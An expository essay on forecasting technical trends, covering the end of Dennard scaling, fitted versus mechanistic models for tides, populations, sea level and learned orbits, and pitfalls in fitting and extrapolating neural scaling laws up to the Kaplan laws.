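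Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, and the company cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Desktop processors ran at about 4 gigahertz in 2016, the year for which the 2001 plan had projected 28.8 gigahertz.

An earlier industry table, which Rusu (2001) reproduced, gave a clock of 2.7 gigahertz for 2008. That looks more accurate in hindsight than the 2001 figures, but it was for signals that cross the whole chip, whereas the 2001 figures were for the faster local clock.

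Manufacturers then began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. If a designer cuts both the clock speed and the voltage of a core by 20%, its power falls to 0.8³, or 51%, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and can do up to 1.6 times the work if programmers can divide the task between them. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that two further generations of shrinking, with a modest cut in voltage, would allow four times as many processors on a chip for the same total power, each about 32% faster.

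Transistors kept shrinking throughout. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor introduced in 2022, has 80 billion of them on 814 square millimetres, 800 times as many as the chip in Taur's calculation. Its clock runs at 1.83 gigahertz, only slightly faster than the 2001 figure in the table above. A forecaster who treated transistor counts and clock speeds as a single trend would have been wrong about one of them.

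### Why the date was harder than the limit

Engineers forecast the end of Dennard scaling, and the reason for it, three decades ahead. A curve fitted to clock speeds or voltages before 2000 could not have predicted this, because leakage was still too small to affect either. Like Mill's listener at Niagara after learning about the ledge of rock, the engineers knew what would stop the trend but not how fast the industry was approaching it.

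The industry's choices strongly affected when Dennard scaling ended. Dennard's scaled-down transistor of 1974 had a channel 1 micrometre long and a 3-volt supply. Under the strict rules, the supply would have reached 1 volt at about 0.33 micrometres. Because manufacturers kept 5 volts for so long and then reduced the supply by about 10 volts per micrometre, they reached 1 volt at about 0.1 micrometres. The difference is three or four generations, or very roughly a decade. Someone in 1974 who knew both the voltage limit and how fast transistors would shrink would still have expected the end in the mid-1990s. Davari, Dennard and Shahidi's forecast of 2004 was much closer, but they were looking only nine years ahead and already knew how voltages had departed from the rules.

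The industry's own planners underestimated how fast transistors would shrink. Semiconductor Digest reported that between the 1999 and 2001 editions of their roadmap, they moved the date for a 25-nanometre gate from about 2013 to 2007 and also predicted that scaling would hit a wall sooner.

Forecasts of leakage turned out too high. In 2003 Kim, Austin and colleagues projected that leakage would use more power than switching in generations below 65 nanometres. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu find that such forecasts failed, and cite a 2014 measurement in which leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

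Leakage did not come to dominate chip power, partly because designers stopped lowering the threshold voltage once doing so no longer saved power. Horowitz and colleagues point out that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, so a designer trying to save power has no reason to let leakage dominate. The physics correctly described what would happen if thresholds kept falling, but forecasters also had to predict how designers would respond.

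The other part was new hardware. Intel introduced high-κ insulators in its processors in 2007, and manufacturers adopted FinFETs during the 2010s. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around a thin upright fin of silicon, so it controls the current better. FinFETs leak orders of magnitude less than the flat transistors they replaced.

None of these workarounds was a complete surprise. In a 2002 presentation, Kahng included multiple cores and FinFETs, and correctly predicted that high-κ insulators would arrive in fast processors in 2007 or later. But he listed them among several candidates, and nobody could calculate from the theory of the transistor which ones would succeed. As late as July 2006, Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote that thinning the gate insulator was over "unless a high-κ solution succeeds".

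Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation for the energy efficiency of today's chips. They estimate the minimum energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires for one arithmetic operation, using a plausible range for each quantity, such as the supply voltage and the length of the wires. Their central estimate is that efficiency can improve about 200-fold from the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, which gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

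Forecasting when chips will reach this limit also requires an observed trend. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling in the efficiency of graphics processors every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023, and a fivefold error in the estimated gain would shift the date by about six years in either direction. This assumes that the trend continues at this rate up to the limit, which the history of Dennard scaling gives little reason to expect. The estimate also covers only chips that turn the energy of each switching operation into heat, as current ones do. Reversible logic, which recovers some of that energy, could in principle exceed the limit, but it is very hard to build.

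## Fitted models tested against mechanistic ones

Engineers used physics to work out the limit for transistors and an observed trend to estimate when they would reach it. In other fields, people have used a fitted rule and a mechanistic theory to forecast the same quantity, which makes the two easier to compare.

### Tides

In 1687 Newton explained that tides occur because the Moon and the Sun pull harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. In the 1770s Laplace derived equations for how an ocean on a rotating planet responds to these pulls. Astronomers could use this theory to calculate the periods of the tides very precisely, but not how high the water would rise at a particular port or how long it would lag behind the Moon. If deep water covered the whole Earth and stayed in balance with the Moon's pull, the sea would rise and fall by about half a metre, but at the head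 of Canada's Bay of Fundy the range can reach 16 metres, because the tide arrives as a wave and the shape of the bay amplifies it.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a way around this problem in the 1860s. His method, harmonic analysis, treats the height of the water at a port as a sum of regular oscillations:

h(t) = Z + H₁cos(ω₁t − g₁) + H₂cos(ω₂t − g₂) + …

Z is the mean level, and each oscillation has a speed ω, a height H and a delay g. The speeds come from astronomy. The Earth turns 15.0411° an hour relative to the stars while the Moon moves 0.5490° in the same direction, so the Moon circles the sky at 14.4921° an hour. It raises two high tides per circuit, so the main lunar tide has twice that speed.

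| Oscillation | Speed (° per hour) | Period (hours) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 28.9841 | 12.42 | Moon's average motion |
| S2 | 30.0000 | 12.00 | Sun's average motion |
| N2 | 28.4397 | 12.66 | Moon's changing distance |
| K1 | 15.0411 | 23.93 | Tilt of the Moon's and Sun's paths |
| O1 | 13.9430 | 25.82 | Tilt of the Moon's path |

The heights and delays, called the port's harmonic constants, come from its own tide gauge. Analysts usually fit them to a year of hourly readings by least squares. Because H cos(ωt − g) equals a cos ωt + b sin ωt for some a and b, the fit is linear and has a single best solution. To forecast, they add up the same oscillations for a later date. The US tide service normally uses 37. To separate two oscillations of similar speed, the record has to be long enough for one to gain a full cycle on the other, which takes 28 days for M2 and N2 but half a year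 for S2 and a smaller oscillation at 30.0821° an hour.

A sum of oscillations looks like the long chain of epicycles that could trace any orbit, except that the analyst can't choose the speeds. This matters a great deal for extrapolation, because an error of 0.001° an hour in a speed estimated from the gauge would grow to 9° after a year and about a quarter of a cycle after ten.

On an open coast in calm weather, tide predictions from fitted models are usually within about 10 centimetres. They don't include the weather, and in the North Sea flood of 1953 the water rose about 3 metres above the predicted tide in places. Calculating tide heights from physics alone is still harder than fitting them. *Accuracy Assessment of Global Barotropic Ocean Tide Models* (Stammer, Ray and colleagues, 2014) found that the best models, which also use observations, had errors of about 0.9 centimetres in the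 deep ocean and 6.5 centimetres at the coast. For M2, the main lunar tide, models that used only the equations of motion and a map of the sea floor were about as accurate as an observation-based solution from around 1980.

Harmonic constants stay accurate only while the port keeps its shape. At Wilmington, North Carolina, the average tidal range has doubled since the 1880s as engineers deepened the shipping channel from about 7 to 15.5 metres, according to *The effect of channel deepening on tides and storm surge* (Familkhalili and Talke, 2016). Constants fitted in the 1880s would now predict the wrong tides there, although the speeds of the tidal constituents haven't changed. A hydrodynamic model can calculate the effect of dredging in advance.

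### Chaotic populations

A correct mechanism can forecast badly if its parameters are wrong. *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (Perretti, Munch and Sugihara, 2013) simulated populations and then forecast them with the same equations that had generated the data. The parameters had to be estimated from noisy counts, and the estimates were often far from the true values. A method with no equations for the population gave the most accurate short-term forecasts.

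This method, state-space reconstruction, finds earlier stretches of the record that resemble the last few counts, then bases its forecast on what followed them. It needed only one series of counts, even where several interacting quantities drove the system.

*Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?* (Hartig and Dormann, 2013) describes a forecasting test on the logistic map, the simplest of the four models used. The map is Nₜ₊₁ = rNₜ(1 − Nₜ/K), where N is the population, r its growth rate and K a limit set by the environment. A simulation with r = 3.7 and K = 1 ran for 100 steps, with random shocks of about 0.5% at each step and errors of about 20% in each count. The forecaster fitted the equation to the first 50 counts and tested it on the other 50.

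At r = 3.7 the map is chaotic, so small differences grow quickly. Without shocks, two populations that start at 0.400 and 0.401 are 0.06 apart after ten steps and about 0.25 apart after fourteen.

Hartig and Dormann blame the fitting method, which scored each value of r by how well a trajectory matched all 50 counts. In a chaotic system, even the true r produces a trajectory that soon diverges from the data. Let σ be the standard deviation of the population. Once the trajectory has diverged, its typical error is √2·σ, because its own variation adds to the population's, while a constant forecast at the average has an error of only σ. The method therefore selected lower values of r, for which the population settles down, and treated the remaining variation as counting error.

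To fix this, they cut the 50 counts into ten pieces of five and let each piece start from its own unknown population, because a trajectory has little time to drift in five steps. Across 50 simulated data sets, the estimates of r were nearly unbiased, and forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters.

This reply is convincing for the logistic map. It is less complete as an answer to the whole paper, because Hartig and Dormann did not refit the other three models, and they compared their own forecast errors with the published figures for the model-free methods instead of running those methods. They also followed the original procedure of starting each test forecast from the true population size, which an ecologist in the field wouldn't know.

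*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* adds a practical argument for equations. A forecaster can check whether a fitted equation reproduces the record's features, then simulate from it to estimate the likely error. Model-free forecasts came with no comparable check. However, *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* cites a comparison of models for wild animal populations in which, for some populations, the most accurate model just repeated the latest count.

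### Sea level

Process-based models of sea level calculate each contribution separately, mainly the expansion of warming water and the loss of ice from glaciers, Greenland and Antarctica. Semi-empirical models fit one relation between global temperature and the rate of rise. Rahmstorf (2007), in *A Semi-Empirical Approach to Projecting Future Sea-Level Rise*, used records from 1880 to 2001 to fit

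dH/dt = a(T − T₀)

where H is sea level and T is temperature relative to the average for 1951–1980. He found that a was 3.4 millimetres a year per degree and T₀ was −0.5 °C. Vermeer and Rahmstorf (2009), in *Global sea level linked to global temperature*, added a term b·dT/dt for the ocean's quick response to warming. That changed a to 5.6 and T₀ to −0.41, with b at −49 millimetres per degree. The negative sign was awkward, since a quick response should make the sea rise faster during warming. They suggested that it might reflect a delay instead.

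The extra term changes the forecast far more than the fit. Both equations describe the twentieth century well, but if the temperature rises steadily from 0.3 °C in 1990 to 3.3 °C in 2100, the 2007 equation gives a sea-level rise of 86 centimetres and the 2009 equation gives 121.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had published a much lower range for sea-level rise in 2007, but that range left out possible future acceleration in ice flow. In 2013 the panel included an estimate of this acceleration and gave its process-based range medium confidence. It gave semi-empirical projections low confidence, noting that some were about twice as high as the process-based ones and that scientists did not agree on their reliability.

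| Projection | Type | Emissions | Rise by about 2100 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2007 | process-based | all scenarios | 18–59 |
| Rahmstorf 2007 | semi-empirical | all scenarios | 50–140 |
| Vermeer and Rahmstorf 2009 | semi-empirical | all scenarios | 75–190 |
| IPCC 2013 | process-based | high | 52–98 |
| Kopp and colleagues 2016 | semi-empirical | high | 52–131 |
| IPCC 2021 | process-based | high | 63–101 |

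The ranges use somewhat different starting years and probabilities, but those from the two approaches have clearly moved closer together. In *Temperature-driven global sea-level variability in the Common Era*, Kopp, Kemp and colleagues (2016) fitted a semi-empirical model to a much longer record, reconstructed from sediments and other evidence, and got a lower range than Vermeer and Rahmstorf. Process-based ranges rose as modellers included more of the ice sheets' behaviour. In 2021 the IPCC again added up separate contributions and gave the result medium confidence. It had low confidence in projections of a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, but said it could not rule out such a rise because some ice-sheet processes are so poorly understood.

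Satellites have measured sea level since 1993, so both approaches now have a partial test. Between 1993 and 2023 the temperature averaged roughly 0.67 °C above the 1951–1980 level. For that warming the 2007 equation gives about 4 millimetres a year and the 2009 equation about 5, while satellites recorded about 3.3. (The 2009 equation leaves out water that dams hold back, which would lower its figure a little.)

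The IPCC's 2007 models, by contrast, projected too little sea-level rise. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) reports an observed rate of 3.2 millimetres a year, against the models' best estimate of 2.0. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IPCC's middle projection from the mid-1990s, also process-based, was only about 1 centimetre too low over 30 years. But that projection noticeably underestimated ice loss from the ice sheets, so the accuracy of its total was partly luck.

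The main reason to doubt a semi-empirical forecast for 2100 is that a single coefficient covers several kinds of ice. Glaciers outside the ice sheets supplied much of the rise in the fitted period, but they hold only enough water to raise the sea by about a third of a metre. Greenland and Antarctica hold enough for about 65 metres and may respond to warming quite differently. The fitted relation therefore depends on what Mill called a collocation, in this case the mix of ice contributing to the rise, and warming will change that mix. A process-based model can represent the change, but it needs ice-sheet parameters that nobody has measured well.

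### Orbits learned by a transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can learn to forecast orbits from examples alone. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the planets' positions at regular intervals, it learned to predict the next ones. Its forecasts for new systems were very accurate. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

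The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. They reasoned that if it had, it would need only a few examples of forces to work out the rest. They trained it further on the true force on each planet at 1% of the recorded points in our solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

In a larger test, the researchers trained the model on the strengths of forces in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, which does not include distance. When the same test was applied to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's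 law all five times.

The simulations left out the planets' pulls on one another, so every planet followed a Kepler ellipse. Nothing in the training data required a law of force, and a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. The force the network had to predict does depend on this mass, but Vafa and colleagues gave it two known forces for every test orbit, from which it could have worked out the missing constant. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that mass did not matter. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses didn't help either.

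In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues entered positions as ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random noise to the training inputs, which taught the network to recover from its own prediction errors when forecasting many steps ahead.

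Those changes improved the forecasts, but the network still fitted ellipses. Newton's forces appeared only when Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

so a network that receives only two positions has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force. The researchers looked for quantities that they could read off the network's internal activity with a linear formula. With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match) and the size and shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, they recovered the ellipse at about 0.998 and the force at about 0.9.

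The ellipse-fitting network made the better forecasts, probably because the formula above amplifies errors in the positions. If both positions contain independent errors of typical size s, then 2 × current − previous contains an error of √5·s, or about 2.2s, before counting any error in the network's estimate of the acceleration. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the errors.

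Liu and colleagues do not show that their network would pass the original test. They looked for forces inside it, while Vafa and colleagues examined how a network handled a new task. Vafa and colleagues also argued that finding a quantity inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. The newer simulations were also easier, with one planet and a constant central mass, so the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. Adding a second, heavy planet would be a useful test.

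### Parameters and changing conditions

These cases differ mostly in how well forecasters can measure the mechanism's parameters and in whether conditions change between the fitted data and the forecast. Astronomers know the speeds of the tidal constituents to many digits, so those are worth taking from theory. But a year of gauge readings measures a coastline's effect on the tide better than most calculations can. The logistic map was the right equation, but its growth rate was estimated from 50 poor counts. An ellipse is enough to forecast a planet's position on an undisturbed orbit, but it would fail if another massive body came near.

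Work on epidemics supports the same conclusion. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* notes that a formula fitted during a lockdown is unlikely to forecast well after the lockdown ends. A mechanistic model can represent the change, but many of its parameters are hard to determine from case counts.

Over short horizons, conditions have less time to change, and neither fitted nor mechanistic models have a reliable advantage. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 models, including both kinds, on simulated outbreaks, forecasting 7 and 14 days ahead. Every model was the best at some point and the worst at another. *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* found that mechanistic models consistently beat a standard statistical one up to six months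 ahead, though the forecasts were well below an unusual peak in February 2008.

Forecasters can also combine the two approaches, as they have for tide tables since Thomson. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) replaces some of a mechanistic model's equations with forecasts taken directly from data, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate. The forecaster still has to choose which equations to keep, but the method improved short-term forecasts when the parameters were very uncertain.

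## Errors in fitting and extrapolating power laws

A fitted law can forecast badly even when conditions stay the same, if the forecaster chose the wrong curve or had too little data to determine the right one. Power laws are especially prone to both problems because many other curves look nearly straight on logarithmic axes.

### Distributions and relations

Besides scaling laws, statisticians use "power law" for a type of distribution, which describes how often each value of a single quantity occurs. In a power-law distribution, the probability of a value x above some minimum is proportional to x^(−α). City sizes are a standard example. The average US city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but this average is a poor summary because so many people live in much larger cities such as New York or Los Angeles.

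Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give a recipe for deciding whether a list of values follows such a distribution:

1. Estimate the minimum and the exponent. For a given minimum m and the n values above it, the best estimate of α is 1 + n/Σ ln(xᵢ/m). The analyst tries different minimums and keeps the one for which the fitted distribution is closest to the data.
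2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit each one in the same way. If no more than 10% of them lie farther from their own fits than the real data do, reject the power law.
3. Calculate how probable the data are under rival distributions, such as the log-normal, and check whether any difference is too large to be chance.

Researchers had often estimated α instead from the slope of a line fitted to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 artificial values with a true α of 2.5. One version of it gave an estimate of 1.39 with a stated uncertainty of 0.05, while the formula in step 1 gave 2.50. They also drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

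Unlike a power-law distribution, a neural scaling law relates two quantities, and the researcher chooses one of them, such as model size, before measuring the other. The chosen sizes are not random draws, so the formula for α doesn't apply. The bias found in histograms is also not evidence against fitting a line to pairs of measurements, which is reasonable if the relation is a pure power law and the errors are proportional to the values. But for both distributions and scaling laws, a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law, and the fit has to be compared with those of other functional forms. Clauset and colleagues point out that two forms that are indistinguishable within the range of the data can give very different forecasts beyond it.

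### A line that goes through the floor

Suppose a model's loss follows L = 1 + 2x^(−0.3) exactly, where x is a measure of scale and 1 is the irreducible loss. A researcher who doesn't know this measures L at four scales and fits a straight line to log L against log x.

| x | True L | Fitted line | True L relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.84 | +5.8% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.12 | −5.6% |
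| 100 | 1.50 | 1.59 | −5.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.18 | +5.6% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.03 | 0.50 | +108% |

The fitted line has a slope of −0.126 and an R² of 0.97. The fit looks good, but the line falls below the loss floor at x ≈ 3,800, less than four times the largest scale measured. At x = 1,000,000, it predicts less than half the true loss.

The floor makes the data curve on a log-log plot. The slope between successive points goes from −0.18 to −0.12 to −0.08, whereas a pure power law would have a constant slope. Leaving the floor out of the fit gives an exponent of 0.126 instead of 0.3. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this omission can easily make real exponents look less than half as large as they are.

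R² gives little warning because almost any steadily falling curve has a high R². A parabola on the same logarithmic axes, with three constants like the true law, passes within 0.2% of all four points and has an R² of 0.99998. But it reaches its minimum at x ≈ 13,000 and then rises to 1.42 at x = 1,000,000. R² alone could not rule out this parabola, though few people would propose a law under which models get worse as they grow.

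Even so, taking logarithms and fitting a straight line is very common. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys 51 papers on scaling and advises against the method in general, because the transformation exaggerates errors in the smallest values. In a scaling study, those are usually the losses of the largest models, which matter most to the extrapolation.

### Estimating the floor

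The researcher can instead fit L = E + A·x^(−b), with the floor E as a third constant. This gives the right answer on the exact data above, but real losses contain noise, and the fitted floor is very sensitive to it.

Three measurements of the same law are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, and the last one, at x = 1,000, is wrong by 1%. The curve can still pass exactly through all three, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. In each cell, the first number applies if the last measured loss is 1% too low, and the second if it is 1% too high.

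| Range of x | Floor (true value 1) | Exponent b (0.30) | Forecast at 1,000,000 (1.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.97, 1.03 | 0.29, 0.31 | 1.01, 1.06 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 0.95, 1.05 | 0.28, 0.32 | 0.99, 1.07 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.79, 1.11 | 0.20, 0.41 | 0.90, 1.12 |

A short range of data makes extrapolation risky because the data hardly bend within it, and only the bend indicates where the floor lies. If the fitted floor is too high, the fitted exponent will be too steep, and these two errors partly cancel near the data but less so farther out. If the researcher knew that the floor was 1, the 1% error would change the forecast in the first row by only about 0.3%.

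### Error and distance

Even with the right form and a known floor, a forecast becomes less certain the farther it goes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a standard result from regression to show how quickly. Let a line pass through K points at logarithmic scales u₁ to u_K, with mean ū, and let S be the sum of their squared distances from ū. An error ε in the logarithm of the quantity measured at u_j changes the forecast at a scale u by

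ε × [1/K + (u − ū)(u_j − ū)/S]

When a power law is fitted to points at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, a 1% error in the value at the last point changes the forecast by 1% at 10,000, by 1.6% at a million and by 2.5% at a billion. The amplification grows linearly with logarithmic distance. Points at the two ends of the range have the most influence on the forecast, while a point at the centre only shifts the line up or down.

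Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, draw the same widening band around a forecast and note that it assumes the floor and the power law are both correct. Published error ranges usually cover measurement noise but not the chance that the curve has the wrong form.

Correlated points also make the error range too narrow. Researchers often save a model at intervals during training and include the loss at each checkpoint in the fit. Checkpoints from one run share the same settings and chance effects, so their errors are correlated. If a researcher takes ten checkpoints from each of four runs, and all ten from a run are off by the same amount, the 40 points contain only four independent errors. A formula that assumes 40 independent errors will give a range about three times too narrow (√10 ≈ 3.2). Farmer and Lafond found a similar problem in technology costs, where each year's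 shock partly carried over into the next.

### Broken power laws

A single power law may describe only part of a curve. Zhao and Ren separate three regimes in how error changes with training data. With very little data, a model can do no better than a best guess, and its error stays on a plateau. With more data, the error falls as a power law, and then it levels off at a floor. A power-law fit that includes points from the plateau will have the wrong slope.

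Slopes can also change partway. In a broken power law, one exponent gives way to another around some scale d:

L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the excess loss falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The smaller the constant f, the sharper the bend between the two. Ethan Caballero and others proposed a law of this type for neural networks in 2023. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Caballero, Jaini and colleagues extended it to several inputs at once, such as model size, data and learning rate, and allowed the loss to rise again where a model overfits. They fitted it to some points and tested it on held-out points, where it extrapolated considerably more accurately than the rival formulas.

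This flexibility requires more data, because each break adds three constants. A law with one break and a floor has six, which cannot be determined from four points. Fitting a formula also cannot reveal where a break lies if its effect is not yet visible in the data. Suppose the example law has a sharp break at x = 10,000 (f = 0.2), where the exponent falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The excess loss differs from the unbroken law's by less than one part in a million at x = 1,000, but is two and a half times as large at x = 1,000,000.

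Ruling out one rival to a power law is therefore little evidence against the others. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, both with floors, on language and on simpler artificial data. The power laws' squared errors were 50 to 100 times smaller when the amount of data varied, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, when model size did. This is good evidence against an exponential, which flattens out much faster, but it does not distinguish a power law from one with a later break or a slightly different floor.

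### What researchers report

Readers often cannot tell which of these errors a published scaling law might contain. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 include a fitted quantitative law, but only 28 describe how the curve was fitted. Analysis code was shared for 19, and scores or saved models for 17. Most of the papers that report the number of data points had fewer than 50, and some had as few as four. Only 13 of the 51 papers involved models with more than 2 billion parameters. Most of the papers report no meaningful check of the fitted law.

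To test how much the unreported choices matter, Li and colleagues refitted laws to three sets of results while changing one choice at a time. Two sets came from other researchers, and the third came from models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters that they trained themselves. They mainly compared the ratio of training tokens to parameters that each law implied would give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. A common rule of thumb puts this compute-optimal ratio at about 20.

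The fitted optimal number of tokens per parameter depended largely on the range of the data. For budgets above 10²² operations, the optimum was below 18 when the fit included only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when it included only runs with at least 22. Dropping all models larger than about 100 million parameters also changed the optimum substantially.

The fitting procedure also affected the resulting law. A computer fits a curve like this by guessing the constants and improving them step by step, and it can get stuck at different answers depending on the initial guess. Li and colleagues tried a grid of 4,500 starting points, a random sample of 100, and several other schemes. The laws fitted to their own models differed between schemes, which they took as a sign of many false optima. Changing the learning rate used to train the models also altered the law dramatically.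 Adding checkpoints from the middle of training sometimes made the fits more stable. Replacing an exact count of arithmetic operations with the approximation C = 6ND had no visible effect.

These refits show that the choices matter but not which ones are right, since nobody knew the true optimum. (One formula from an earlier study was at least easy to reject. However they fitted it, it implied that the ideal training set contains a single data point.)

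### Small models and their settings

Li and colleagues' results gave other researchers a reason to distrust laws fitted to small models. Lourie and colleagues argue that the main problem is poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. A scaling law is supposed to describe the best loss available at each scale, so badly chosen settings put a point above the curve.

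They trained models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, trying 826 to 934 random combinations of seven hyperparameters at each size. They fitted the usual joint law, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, to the best losses. They used models of 67 and 134 million parameters to compare fitting methods and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test.

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
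| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | Clear law, weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need more tuning attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The best of four attempts would come that close 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. Too little tuning adds noise and tends to make the small models look worse than they are, which changes the slope of the fitted curve.

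Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter, which they estimate falls to one as models grow. Under their approximation, if 100 attempts are enough when two hyperparameters matter, about 14 are enough when one does, and more than 850 are needed when three do. The calculation leaves out the random variation between otherwise identical runs.

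When the models were tuned thoroughly and the learning rate was lowered toward the end of training, the law predicted the losses of the 268-million-parameter models with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. Lowering the learning rate cut the squared error on this test by 98%. The method of counting parameters made little difference. Li and colleagues had found that it could greatly change the recommended split between parameters and data, but they often studied far larger scales, and two laws can predict similar losses while recommending different splits.

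Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest of eight training lengths from every fit because doing so improved the predictions for the middle sizes. This probably made the result look slightly better, but the final test is still fair because they had set the largest models aside. However, the test covers only an eightfold increase in parameters.

They are much less optimistic about longer extrapolations. They fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The curves agreed well near the data but gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss, and the forecast approaches that estimate as the extrapolation gets longer.

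Transformers contain layers that rescale the network's internal signals, and designers can put these before each main step (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at every size that Lourie and colleagues tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed, and post-norm did better at larger sizes. When they fitted a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They recommend pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune, and give more weight to the comparison near the data. This seems right, since the crossing depended on the floor, which is the least reliable constant in the fit.

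Small experiments are still attractive because they use little compute. If training data grow in proportion to parameters, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 65,000 models with 4 million.

### Checks that expose the errors

The most useful check is to hindcast the largest runs with a law fitted only to the smaller ones. In the example with a floor of 1, a straight line fitted to the first three points has an R² of 0.99 but predicts a loss of 1.04 at x = 1,000, 17% below the true value of 1.25. The line fitted to all four points was off by at most 6%.

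The held-out runs should be about as far from the fitted data, on a log scale, as the real forecast will be. A parabola through the first three points is only 1.2% too high at 1,000, so it would pass a test at ten times the largest fitted size, but it is badly wrong at a million. Researchers rarely have the budget to test at the full distance, but they can hold out two or more sizes and check whether the error grows with size.

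If the fitted form is right, the residuals, which are the differences between the data and the fitted curve, should scatter above and below zero without a pattern. This is easy to check by plotting them. In the example they run plus, minus, minus, plus, as they do when a straight line is fitted to curved data. Four points could show this pattern by chance, but it would be very unlikely with twenty. Repeating a few runs with different random seeds shows how large the scatter should be. If seeds change the loss by 0.5%, residuals of 5% mean that the curve is wrong. The Titius–Bode rule's errors were likewise too large to attribute to the astronomers' instruments.

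Refitting after dropping the smallest models, and then the largest, tests whether the exponent and the floor depend on the range of model sizes. Resampling whole runs instead of single checkpoints gives an error range that accounts for the correlation between checkpoints from the same run. Fitting two or three plausible functional forms and publishing all their forecasts also helps. Where the forecasts begin to differ by more than is acceptable for the decision, more data from models of the same size won't help much, and the next measurement has to come from a larger model.

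## The Kaplan scaling laws and their revision by Chinchilla

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University fitted scaling laws that favoured very large models, and the developers of GPT-3 and several later models relied on them. In 2022 a team at DeepMind measured the same trade-off and got a different exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. For a budget of about 6 × 10²³ operations, among the largest at the time, the best model size under the 2020 law was about seven times that under the 2022 law.

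### Three laws without a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into a form the network can work with. For each of parameters, data and compute, they fitted a pure power law to the loss when only that factor limited it.

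| What limits the loss | Fitted law | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076 | Loss falls by 16% |
| Training tokens | L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095 | Loss falls by 20% |
| Compute, used as efficiently as possible | L = (2.7 × 10²⁸/C)^0.050 | Loss falls by 11% |

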